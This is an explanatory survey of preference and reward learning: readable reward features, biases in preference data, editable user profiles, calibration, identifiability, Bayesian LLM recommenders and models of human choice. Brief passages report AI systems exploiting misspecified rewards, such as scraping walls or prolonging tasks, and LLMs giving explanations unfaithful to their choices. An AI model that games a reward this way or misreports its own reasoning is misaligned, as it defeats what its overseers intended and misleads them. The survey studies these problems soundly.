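r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z measures how active each feature is. SARM learns the weights from ordinary comparisons, so nobody has to rate responses on separate qualities. Readable features evidently don't have to reduce accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model with nearly twice as many parameters. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4.

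Reading the features takes some effort, though. The largest version has 65,536 of them, and up to 192 can be active for one response. The descriptions are also less precise than they sound. One feature with a negative weight supposedly detects derogatory and offensive content, but it also activates on a mild joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar. A feature for "ethical considerations" has a positive weight, and the texts that activate it include a stock closing line inviting further questions. A developer who raised that weight to encourage ethical answers might also get more responses that end with such a line.

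To test an edit, Zhang, Shi and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses by a constant. The rewards of good responses to safety prompts rose clearly, and those of all other responses hardly changed. Part of this result follows from the formula, since changing a weight can't affect a response for which the feature is inactive. The experiment also showed that the feature was mostly inactive for the responses it shouldn't affect. It doesn't show how a language model trained on the edited reward would behave.

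Adding named features to h, the network's own list of features, makes the reward less readable than replacing h with them. Oprea and Bâra add a response's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. This improved predictions, but the network can also detect length from the text, so length can affect the reward in two ways, and its stated weight covers only one. They also use SHAP, which averages how much the reward changes when a feature is added to each possible combination of the others. SHAP can describe a reward after training, but it doesn't provide a weight to adjust.

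### What the preference data contained

An unwanted preference often comes from the comparisons, so a developer may want to inspect them before training a model on them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called WIMHF. It computes a list of numbers for each response in a pair, subtracts one list from the other, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has only 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature, and a second one checks the description against 300 other pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects the choice between responses of equal length.

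Across seven datasets, these features captured on average 84% of the improvement over guessing that was possible with the full lists of numbers, and 67% of the improvement a fine-tuned reward model achieved. The list of named features therefore leaves out about a third of what the reward model had learned.

Some of the named features were unwelcome. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The refusals were often correct, and the winning responses were often unsafe. In Anthropic's comparisons, people disliked expressions of uncertainty, which could teach a model to be overconfident. In a dataset called Community Alignment, stressing sustainability lowered the chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The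 examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model could still learn to score responses that stress sustainability lower, even on questions where it matters.

That last case shows why a readable feature needs interpretation. The regression finds features that correlate with people's choices, but those features may not be the reasons for the choices. The explanations that some annotators wrote for their choices provide some independent evidence that the features reflect their reasons. According to a language model judge, 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

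Movva and colleagues then corrected the LMArena data by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They trained a new reward model on the corrected data, and accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Changes in the other scores were within the margin of error. Developers who edit data this way replace what the voters wanted with what they think the voters should have wanted, but at least they do so openly.

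The same features let a developer decide which tastes to personalise. For each annotator, Movva and colleagues adjusted only the weight for preferring paragraphs to lists, and left the political features unchanged. This improved predictions slightly, by up to 1.1 points of ROC-AUC after 16 conversations.

### A readable transcript and an unreadable prediction

When a language model questions the reader, all the information the system has about her is in plain English. She can read the transcript, find the sentence that describes her as a fan of celebrity stories, and delete it. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposes basing recommendations solely on a similar written summary, so that no hidden record of the user can influence them. But the summary doesn't show how the language model gets from "likes physics" to a probability of 0.7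 for an article about telescopes. The model computes that probability using billions of parameters, as a reward model does.

Editing a profile can fail to change the recommendations as intended. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) describes a test with 200 users whose written profiles mentioned liking something, such as beach films. A language model rewrote each profile to say that the user disliked it, and the researchers counted how many such films remained in the top ten recommendations. The recommender had been trained mostly on favourable reviews, so hardly any of the profiles in its training data mentioned a dislike. The researchers conclude that it needs more dislikes in that data before edits like this take proper effect. *TEARS* (2024) sets out a wider range of tests, from correcting a badly wrong summary to adjusting a small detail.

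Edits also have to last. If the reader deletes celebrity stories from her profile but opens one the following week, a program that keeps updating the profile may put them back. *CLEAR* (2026), which connects an editable profile to a working recommendation service, gives the user's edits lasting priority.

She could ask the language model to explain a prediction, but its explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the prediction. Two studies have compared models' explanations with their choices. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to weigh the attributes of options in particular ways, then asked the models what weights they used. The reported weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights estimated from the models' choices, and training on accurate reports raised the correlation. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*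 (2026) asked models which attribute had decided a choice, and their answers matched the attribute estimated from their choices 61.0% of the time. Only some of the mismatches were close calls between attributes. Because both studies estimate the true weights from choices, overlapping attributes could make an accurate explanation look wrong. The models were also explaining their own choices, and they might explain predictions about somebody else better or worse.

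Testing an edit is more reliable than asking the model about it. A program can predict the reader's verdict on 100 articles, delete one sentence from her transcript, and predict the verdicts again. If she deletes the remark that she skips disputes over research funding, the probabilities for articles on funding should rise and those for articles on gardening should stay the same. The program can also reword the remark without changing its meaning, and then none of the probabilities should change. These checks show the reader what her correction will do before she relies on it, but they don't explain how the model reaches its predictions.

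## Can each method say how much a person values one thing against another?

Suppose a travel site is deciding whether to show a passenger a flight that is two hours shorter and costs $50 more. The site needs to know her trade-off rate, which is how much money an hour saved is worth to her, and not just that she likes short flights and low prices. It also needs a margin of error, because $40 give or take $5 is a much better guide than $40 give or take $40. Finally, it needs a calibrated probability that she will pick this flight.

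With hand-crafted features, the trade-off rate is one weight divided by another. If each hour saved adds 0.8 to a traveler's reward and each $100 saved adds 2, an hour is worth 0.8/2 of $100, or $40. A flight that is two hours shorter but costs $50 more gains 1.6 for time and loses 1 for price, so its reward is 0.6 higher and she picks it with probability 0.65.

### What comparisons leave open

Only differences in reward affect choices, so a program has to set the zero point itself. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the rewards of all the options add up to zero. Bıyık and colleagues' Gaussian process method instead sets the reward of one arbitrary point to zero, which doesn't rule out any preferences.

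Comparisons also leave the size of the weights open. To see why, we can add a consistency coefficient β to the Bradley-Terry formula, where a higher β means less noise in the answers:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here are three passengers choosing between the same two flights:

| Weight per hour | Weight per $100 | β | Probability of the shorter flight | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
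| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.65 | $40 |
| 1.6 | 4 | 1 | 0.77 | $40 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 0.77 | $40 |

Doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving the noise. The passenger in the second row wants everything twice as much as the one in the first row, while the passenger in the third row only answers more consistently. No number of questions about flights could distinguish the second passenger from the third. In the pilot by Basu and colleagues, β was about 3.5 times as high when a feature question followed each comparison. A program with a fixed β would have inferred weights about 3.5 times as large, as if the extra question had made people care that much more about everything.

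Multiplying all of a person's weights by the same factor doesn't change their trade-off rates, because the factor cancels when we divide one weight by another. We can therefore compare how many dollars an hour is worth to two people, even though a dollar may matter more to one of them than to the other.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains unknown even with unlimited data. Two reward functions that lead to exactly the same answers are indistinguishable, so a method can at best find the group of functions that contains the true one. This is called partial identifiability, and the size of the group depends on what people compare:

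| What people compare | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with Bradley-Terry noise of known size | Nothing, for moments that can actually occur |
| Whole trajectories, with the same noise | The zero point, and when during a trajectory the reward arrives |
| Clips of any length, without mistakes | The scale at least, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
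| Gambles between whole trajectories, without mistakes | The zero point, the scale, and when the reward arrives |

Comparisons of whole drives can fail to show when a reward is given. For example, a reward function could give a car 2 points for entering a motorway and take them back when it leaves. If every drive ends off the motorway, these points don't affect any drive's total (ignoring any discount for later rewards), so comparing whole drives can't reveal them. Comparisons of short clips can, but the first row of the table also requires clips of different lengths. If every clip lasts two seconds, adding 1 to the reward at every moment doesn't change any answer. It could still change what a robot learns to do, because it rewards the robot for making a task last longer.

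People's mistakes make their answers more informative about how strongly they prefer one thing to another. Suppose a news reader always picks science over gardening and gardening over politics. Rewards of 2, 0 and −1 fit her choices, but so do 100, 0 and −0.1. If she instead picks science over gardening 88% of the time and gardening over politics 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies reward gaps of 2 and 1. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise in her choices, so a wrong model of how people choose can produce wrong gaps.

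Choices between gambles can show the relative sizes of differences in reward without relying on noise in those choices. Suppose the reader is indifferent between a gardening article and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of a science article and a two-in-three chance of a political one. If she maximises her expected reward, the reward for gardening must be a third of the way from the reward for politics to the reward for science, as it is when science has a reward of 2, gardening 0 and politics −1.

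A weighted sum also helps, because it assumes that every hour is worth the same amount. If a perfectly consistent passenger pays $39 to save an hour but refuses to pay $41, we know her rate to within $2. Stanford's course describes a binary search for the ratio of two weights, in which each answer halves the remaining range. Seven answers would narrow a range of $0 to $128 to one $1 wide. Real passengers answer inconsistently when the price is close to their limit, so the search would need to repeat questions or keep a probability distribution over the rate and update it after each answer.

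### A margin of error for the trade-off rate

A program can draw several thousand pairs of weights from the posterior, divide one weight by the other in each pair, and report the range containing the middle 95% of the ratios.

Suppose half the questions offer the passenger a flight that is two hours shorter for $50 more, and the other half offer one that is an hour shorter for $100 more. She pays the $50 about 65% of the time and the $100 about 23% of the time, which fits weights of 0.8 and 2. Stanford's course gives a common approximation to the posterior, a bell curve centred on the best-fitting weights with covariance

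C ≈ [I/σ₀² + Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ]⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, σ₀ is the spread of the prior, x lists the differences in features between the two options in a question, p is the predicted probability of the answer, and the sum runs over all the questions. With a very wide prior, the intervals for the value of an hour are:

| Answers | Middle 95% |
|---|---|
| 50 | $17 to $68 |
| 100 | $26 to $56 |
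| 400 | $33 to $47 |

It is important to draw the time and price weights together from the posterior, because a program that overestimates one has probably overestimated the other too, and these errors partly cancel in the ratio. After 100 answers, the standard error is 0.23 for the time weight and 0.49 for the price weight, and treating the errors as independent would more than double the ratio's margin of error. With very few answers, the posterior may include price weights close to zero, which make some of the ratios enormous.

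The interval can also be too narrow. Suppose every shorter flight in the questions was also non-stop, but the site has no feature for stops. A passenger's true weights are 0.6 per hour, 2.4 per $100 and 0.6 for a non-stop flight. The difference in reward is 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.6 for the $50 offer and 0.6 − 2.4 + 0.6 = −1.2 for the $100 offer, the same as before. She values an hour at $25 and a non-stop flight at another $25. The program still estimates that she values an hour at $40, and after 400 answers its interval excludes the true value by a wide margin.

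Repeating questions can have a similar effect. If the site asks 100 questions four times each and the passenger repeats the answers she remembers, the site has the evidence of 100 answers but will report the interval for 400. The calculation also assumes a constant rate. If she would pay more to shorten a 12-hour flight than a two-hour one, an interval based on short flights is a poor guide to long ones.

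A Gaussian process has no weights to divide, but it does give a margin of error for the difference between two rewards:

variance of the difference = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 × covariance

Suppose the estimated rewards for two drives each have a standard error of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the difference between the rewards has a standard error of 0.71. If the errors have a correlation of 0.88, that falls to 0.24. The program can therefore infer fairly reliably which of two similar drives a person prefers, even when its estimates of how much she likes each one are imprecise.

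### What a reward model's score means

A reward model has no separate weight for time or price, but a program can estimate the trade-off by changing one option's description until its reward matches another's. If a six-hour flight for $300 gets the same reward as a five-hour flight for $340, saving that hour is worth $40 under the model. Saving the next hour may be worth $10, and the figures may change when the program rewords the descriptions, because training doesn't require a constant rate.

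Comparing scores across prompts is riskier. People compare two responses to the same prompt, so training never compares a poem's score with a tax answer's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves a reward model's predicted choices unchanged. For example, adding 10 to the score of every response to a request for a poem wouldn't change the probability of any training comparison. If a poem scores 5 and a tax answer scores 3, we can't conclude that the person values the poem more, and a rule that rejects every response below 4 could set a different standard for each prompt. The shift that InstructGPT's developers applied doesn't solve this, because it only sets the average across all prompts.

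*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also warns against reading a single score as the probability that a response is correct, and recommends an extra calibration step for uses such as safety checks. For choices between two responses, a simple calibration multiplies every difference in reward by a constant fitted to held-out choices. Suppose a model's predictions of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a difference in reward of 2.94, and 0.80 to 1.39, so the developer would multiply by 0.47. The rankings stay the same. A single constant can't fix a model that is overconfident about poems and underconfident about tax, because the two topics need different constants.

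In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They converted each model's scores for four responses into a probability that each response was the correct one. They sorted these probabilities into ten bins and measured the gap in each bin between the average probability and how often the responses were correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of probabilities in each bin. If half of a model's probabilities are 0.9 and those responses are correct 80% of the time, and the other half are 0.6 and those responses are correct 60% of the time, the error is 0.05.

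More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but not always, so a developer can't infer calibration from a model's place on the leaderboard. The correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small mistake can make a mathematical answer completely wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide in mathematics. Their test measures calibration against the responses the benchmark counts as correct, so it doesn't show whether a predicted 0.7 matches how often people would choose a response.

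A separate experiment on people's rankings of films and German political parties addresses that question more directly. Models that gave each option a single score were generally poorly calibrated. Training a separate classifier for each pair and recalibrating it gave the best probabilities for pairs, but these became poorly calibrated when the researchers converted them into one score per option. Some of the error may therefore come from forcing people's preferences onto a single scale. The datasets were small, with 602 film rankings and 170 party rankings.

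A model can be perfectly calibrated on pairs and still poorly predict what someone likes best. In an example adapted from Thies and colleagues, a reader is equally likely to rank science, gardening and politics in any of the six possible orders. A model assigns a probability of one third to science–gardening–politics, one third to the reverse, and one twelfth to each of the other four. In every pair, it correctly gives each topic a 0.5 chance of ranking above the other. But it gives gardening a one-in-six chance of coming first, when the true chance is one in three.

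A probability that is calibrated for a group may also be wrong for every person in it, as with the newspaper readers who were split 70 to 30 between science and politics.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a model that outputs a probability distribution over possible rewards for each option instead of a single number. The probability that someone prefers A to B is the probability that a reward drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. The paper shows that the Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of this approach under particular assumptions about the distributions.

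Suppose article A always has a reward of 3, while article B has a reward of 2 with probability 0.8 and 7 with probability 0.2. Both average 3, but A has the higher reward 80% of the time. With a single score per article, the Bradley-Terry model could match that 80% only by giving A a higher score than B. A distribution of rewards for each article can represent both the equal averages and A's 80% chance of having the higher reward.

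Spread can have several causes, though. Readers may disagree about B, one reader may change her mind from day to day, or the model may have seen too few articles like it. More data of the same kind reduces only the spread from the last cause, and the spread alone doesn't show which cause is responsible. Thies and colleagues describe work by Halpern and others that deals with disagreement directly by training a group of reward functions whose combined predictions match the split among annotators. In the newspaper example, about 70% of the functions might score science higher and 30% might score politics higher.

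### Asking a language model for a probability

In the GATE study, GPT-4 tended to make the same yes-or-no prediction for every item in a test set. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's implicit threshold for predicting yes may have been wrong. Suppose the model would give three articles probabilities of 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9, but the reader wants only the last. With a threshold of 0.5, the model predicts yes for all three. The probabilities still rank the wanted article first, so a developer could correct the predictions by raising the threshold to 0.8.

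The researchers therefore asked GPT-4 for a probability. The model had to write it as a number between 0 and 1, because OpenAI's interface didn't give them its own probabilities for the words "yes" and "no". They also wanted to give credit for appropriate uncertainty, since some preferences are impossible to guess. Participants disagreed considerably about the test items, with an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as a 77% to 23% split between the two answers.

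A written probability may not be calibrated, and the study's main score, the probability given to the person's actual answer, wasn't designed to test calibration. Suppose a reader says yes to 70% of articles of a certain kind. A model that always predicts a 0.7 chance of yes scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, but one that always predicts 1 scores 0.70. Exaggerated predictions can therefore score higher, whereas the logarithmic loss used to train reward models is lowest on average when the model predicts 0.7.

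The number also isn't a trade-off rate. A prediction of 0.7 could mean that the reader probably likes the article a little, or that she either loves it or hates it and the model isn't sure which.

### Teaching a language model to update like a Bayesian

To give a trustworthy probability, a language model needs sensible starting assumptions (priors) and has to revise them correctly after each answer. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sequences of biased coin flips and found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule, and that most of the errors came from poor priors. The task was much simpler than inferring tastes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that, in a game of 20 Questions, models without a reasoning mode diverged substantially from the exact posterior after a few questions. With reasoning switched on, recent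 models came close to it, however many questions they had asked.

A poor prior can spoil recommendations even when the updates are correct. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that untrained language models often act as if everyone wants the cheapest option. Suppose a model initially assigns a 90% probability to a passenger caring only about price, and each of her choices is three times as probable if she cares about time instead. That probability falls to 75% after one choice, 50% after two and 25% after three, which is slow when the conversation has only five rounds.

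In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained language models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. In each of five rounds, the program recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then sees which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's weight for each feature is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are at most 625 combinations of weights. The program updates the probability of each combination after every choice and recommends the flight with the highest expected reward.

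The researchers trained one model on the program's recommendations and another on the flights the users wanted. The recommendations made better training material, even though they were sometimes wrong because a user's early choices don't determine the weights. One plausible reason is that they show what a model should conclude from the evidence so far, whereas the correct answer may depend on tastes the user hasn't yet revealed. Qiu and colleagues concluded that language models can learn this kind of reasoning from examples and apply it in new domains.

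A follow-up examined what the training had changed inside the models. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, report these results for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters:

| Measure | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the program's recommendation | 0.69 | 0.84 |
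| Correlation between the model's uncertainty and the program's | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Correct response to an implanted belief | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Agreement when a formula uses the model's decoded beliefs | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Choosing at random would give an agreement of 0.33, and the untrained model did little better. The model trained on the Bayesian program also made more reasonable mistakes than the model trained on correct answers. When it disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the model trained on correct answers.

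To implant a belief, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over 500 examples of users who cared strongly about a feature, such as price, and mixed the average into other conversations. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when Bayes' rule required it and stayed the same when it didn't. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the model trained on correct answers seems to have made little use of such beliefs. The other model used them, though not fully. The researchers had to alter eight layers and 33 tokens together, because changing a single position had no effect.

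They also decoded each model's beliefs about the weights and put them into the program's formula for expected reward. This barely improved the recommendations of the model trained on the Bayesian program, from 0.84 to 0.86, so most of its remaining errors seem to come from its beliefs. The model trained on correct answers improved from 0.69 to 0.78, which suggests that it held useful information about users that its own recommendations didn't reflect.

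The training did not produce dependable probabilities. Both trained models put more probability on their chosen flight than the program did. Agreement also fell significantly when three of a user's choices were random, which is when a good estimate of uncertainty matters most. A model can recommend a good flight even if its margin of error is wrong. A program that puts all its probability on a price weight of 0.5 recommends the same flight as one that splits its probability equally between 0 and 1, because expected reward depends only on the average weight. The simulated users were also easier to learn from than real passengers, because they always picked the flight with the highest reward except in the noise tests.

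*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a Bayesian program that recommends films. Before each recommendation, the model writes down its average estimate of every weight and the resulting reward for every film, then picks the film with the highest reward. A person can divide one written weight by another to get a trade-off rate, and can check the model's arithmetic. But the model writes only the averages for this task, so the rate comes without a margin of error. Handa and colleagues' method can supply one because it keeps a posterior over the weights.

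## What if people's answers do not reflect what they want?

Suppose the news reader prefers celebrity stories to science articles, but usually picks science when a newspaper asks, because it sounds more respectable. Her true reward for science is 1 lower than for celebrity stories, but respectability adds 2 to the reward for science when she answers. She therefore picks science with probability 0.73, and a program that uses the Bradley-Terry formula infers that science is worth 1 more to her. The standard error of that estimate falls from about 0.23 after 100 answers to about 0.02 after 10,000, so the program assigns near certainty to the false conclusion that she prefers science. Held-out answers won't expose the mistake, because respectability influences them too.

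All three methods need an assumption about how people's answers relate to what they want. Programs that learn feature weights or reward models usually assume that people choose what they want, apart from random mistakes. When a language model asks the questions, the assumption is implicit, but the model still has to predict whether someone who says she loves physics would open an article about it.

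### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

One might hope to learn the right assumption from the person's behaviour as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't supply it. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). If the reader opens a celebrity story every evening, all of these explanations fit:

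| What she wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| Celebrity stories | She picks what she wants |
| Science articles | She means to pick science but gives in to temptation |
| Nothing in particular | She opens celebrity stories out of habit, whatever she wants |
| To avoid celebrity stories | She always picks what she wants least |

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces a person's behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward and always return that behaviour. Knowing what she would do in every possible situation wouldn't identify her reward function, since different pairs of planner and reward function can predict the same behaviour in all of them. Whatever a program then does on her behalf, its loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

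A preference for simple explanations may not eliminate the last two rows of the table, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that just describes the behaviour. The habit explanation is that program plus a few characters that set every reward to 0, so it is one of the shortest available. A sensible explanation also has to record when she gives in to temptation and how strongly, so it is probably longer.

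Every sensible explanation of a reader's choices has an opposite of nearly the same length. The opposite reverses the sign of all her rewards and has her pick the worst option instead of the best, so it predicts the same choices. This takes only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether she loves science or hates it.

These results hold for any reasonable programming language, although one could design a strange language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The researchers conjecture that sensible explanations are long, and they support this with examples. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates wants from biases would have to include many such details.

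Their poker example shows how two opposite goals can lead to the same move. Alice has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence, and she stays in. She may want money and have worked out that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

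We could ask Alice what she wants, but her answer is also behaviour, and she might have reasons to hide the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values vary with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

### Which assumptions restore inference?

People infer one another's goals every day, and they often agree about when a friend is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Their theorem rules out inferring goals without such assumptions, but a few modest ones may be enough.

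Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a machine can infer about what people want from a few assumptions. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out that she picks what she wants least in every task. They therefore also assume either that she comes close to doing what is best for her, or that we already know what she wants in some tasks. In the second case, for example, a researcher could watch her play a game with a known score, learn what mistakes she tends to make, and allow for them in other tasks.

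The people in the experiment were simulated. They moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and most had a bias, such as overconfidence or a weakness for nearby rewards. A neural network learned to imitate their planning, and the researchers worked backwards through it to infer the rewards. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner earned when it pursued the inferred reward:

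| Simulated person | Assuming no mistakes | Assuming random mistakes | Learning from tasks with known rewards | Learning, starting from a near-perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Makes random mistakes | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Makes random mistakes and is easily tempted | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

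A wrong assumption did the most damage when the program mistook random slips for deliberate choices. Learning the planner was safer on average, but only with the extra assumptions. When the researchers learned the planner and the rewards together without the near-perfect starting point, the average fell to 2.6%.

The neural network was also an imprecise planner. An exact planning formula that assumed no mistakes did better than either kind of learning for all six types of person who made no random mistakes, even though five of those types were biased. The formula earned only 8.7% with the person who made random mistakes. Shah and colleagues conclude that programs need something between learning every bias from data and relying on a fixed model of human error. Their method also used 8,000 examples of behaviour, far more than one person is likely to provide.

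Psychology can supply some of the missing assumptions. Suppose a student starts a two-week paper a month early and still misses the deadline. If we know that people underestimate how long tasks take, we can infer that she wanted to finish on time. If we wrongly assume instead that she gave in to immediate pleasure, we might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night.

### Do people judge a clip by its rewards or by its decisions?

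When a passenger compares two clips of driving, most programs assume that she adds up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that she judges how far each clip departs from the best course available. They call this departure regret:

regret = V(start) − [reward collected + V(end)]

Here V is the highest total reward that can still be earned from a given point. A clip with no bad decisions has a regret of 0. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is the logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

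The two assumptions can give opposite predictions. Suppose a crash is worth −10, a scrape is worth −2 and everything else is worth 0. In clip A, a car starts out safe and speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends before the crash but after it has become unavoidable. In clip B, a car starts so close to the wall that it cannot avoid at least a scrape, and it scrapes the wall and drives away.

| | Clip A: heading for a crash | Clip B: escaping with a scrape |
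|---|---|---|
| V at the start | 0 | −2 |
| Reward collected | 0 | −2 |
| V at the end | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 10 | 0 |

If the passenger compares rewards collected, she prefers clip A with probability 0.88. If she compares regret, she is almost certain to prefer clip B, as most people probably would. A program that assumes she compares rewards collected must then attribute her choice of B to what happened within the clips, and may infer that scraping a wall is better than driving towards one. A car trained on the inferred reward might scrape walls on purpose.

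The two models also differ in how they handle luck. Knox and colleagues use a version of the regret formula that removes the effects of luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. The models make the same predictions when chance plays no part and both clips start from the same point and run to the end of the task.

Answers based on regret can also reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, which comparisons of total reward between equally long clips miss. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes before reaching a goal. If we add 2 points to every step, the agent does best by wandering forever, and moving towards the goal becomes a mistake. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret are always enough to identify a reward function with the same best courses of action as the true one, even if people never answer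 at random.

But a program that uses the regret model has to estimate V for every reward function it considers, which takes much more computation. The model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The participants had been taught the rewards as dollar amounts, including $50 for reaching the destination and −$50 for hitting a sheep. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer a person actually gave, compared with about 54% for the model that adds up rewards and 50% for guessing (average losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). The regret model therefore fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

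For a given difference in reward collected between two clips, people still tended to favour the one that improved the van's position more. With about 180 or more answers, both models always led to near-optimal driving, but with fewer than 100, the regret model did so more often.

### Training people to answer as the model assumes

If people don't answer as a model assumes, a developer can change the model or try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach. They showed some people each clip's regret or collected reward. They trained others to calculate one of these numbers and use it to choose. For a third group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making".

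| Method | Model people should follow | People (treated, control) | Did answers fit the model better? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Reward collected | 39, 42 | Yes | Better |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Better |
| Training | Reward collected | 10, 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Reward collected | 10, 10 | Yes | Better |
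| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10, 10 | No clear change | Better |
| Changing the question | Reward collected | 9, 9 | Yes | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9, 9 | Slightly, not significant | Better |

Showing people the numbers was only a test of principle, because a program that already had the reward function wouldn't need their answers. Training worked well within one game. In a different game, people trained to use regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained to add up rewards, which may be why their answers didn't shift.

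The groups used to test training and question wording were very small. Each trained person gave 50 answers, and the significance tests compare individual answers, which aren't independent when they come from the same person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but in one of their results it made them worse. They attribute this result to the ambiguity of comparisons based on collected reward, which can leave the reward undetermined even when people follow a model closely.

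Question wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers wanted people to count luck as well as decisions, so they asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The answers instead shifted significantly towards the regret model, which ignores luck.

Language models have so far left less room for such training, because developers usually treat each response as a single step, and for single steps the models of preference are largely the same. The choice between them could matter more for long conversations.

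### A better measurement or a different one?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people turn their reward functions into answers, not the reward functions themselves. That is plausible in their experiments, because they taught everyone the same rewards, and someone who knows that a coin is worth a dollar still knows it after answering a question about decisions. The training is then like asking people to give distances in kilometres instead of miles.

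It is harder to be sure about the news reader, because nobody taught her what to want. If she has no settled view, asking her which article is the better decision may lead her to form one, or to repeat the respectable answer. Researchers could check by training one group to judge by reward collected and a similar group to judge by regret, then fitting each group's answers with the matching model. If the training changed only how people answered, the rewards inferred from the two groups should be about the same wherever both kinds of answer can determine them.

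People may also deliberately answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. Such answers are misleading if the developer wants to know the annotators' own tastes, but may be exactly right if the aim is to learn how annotators think the system should behave.

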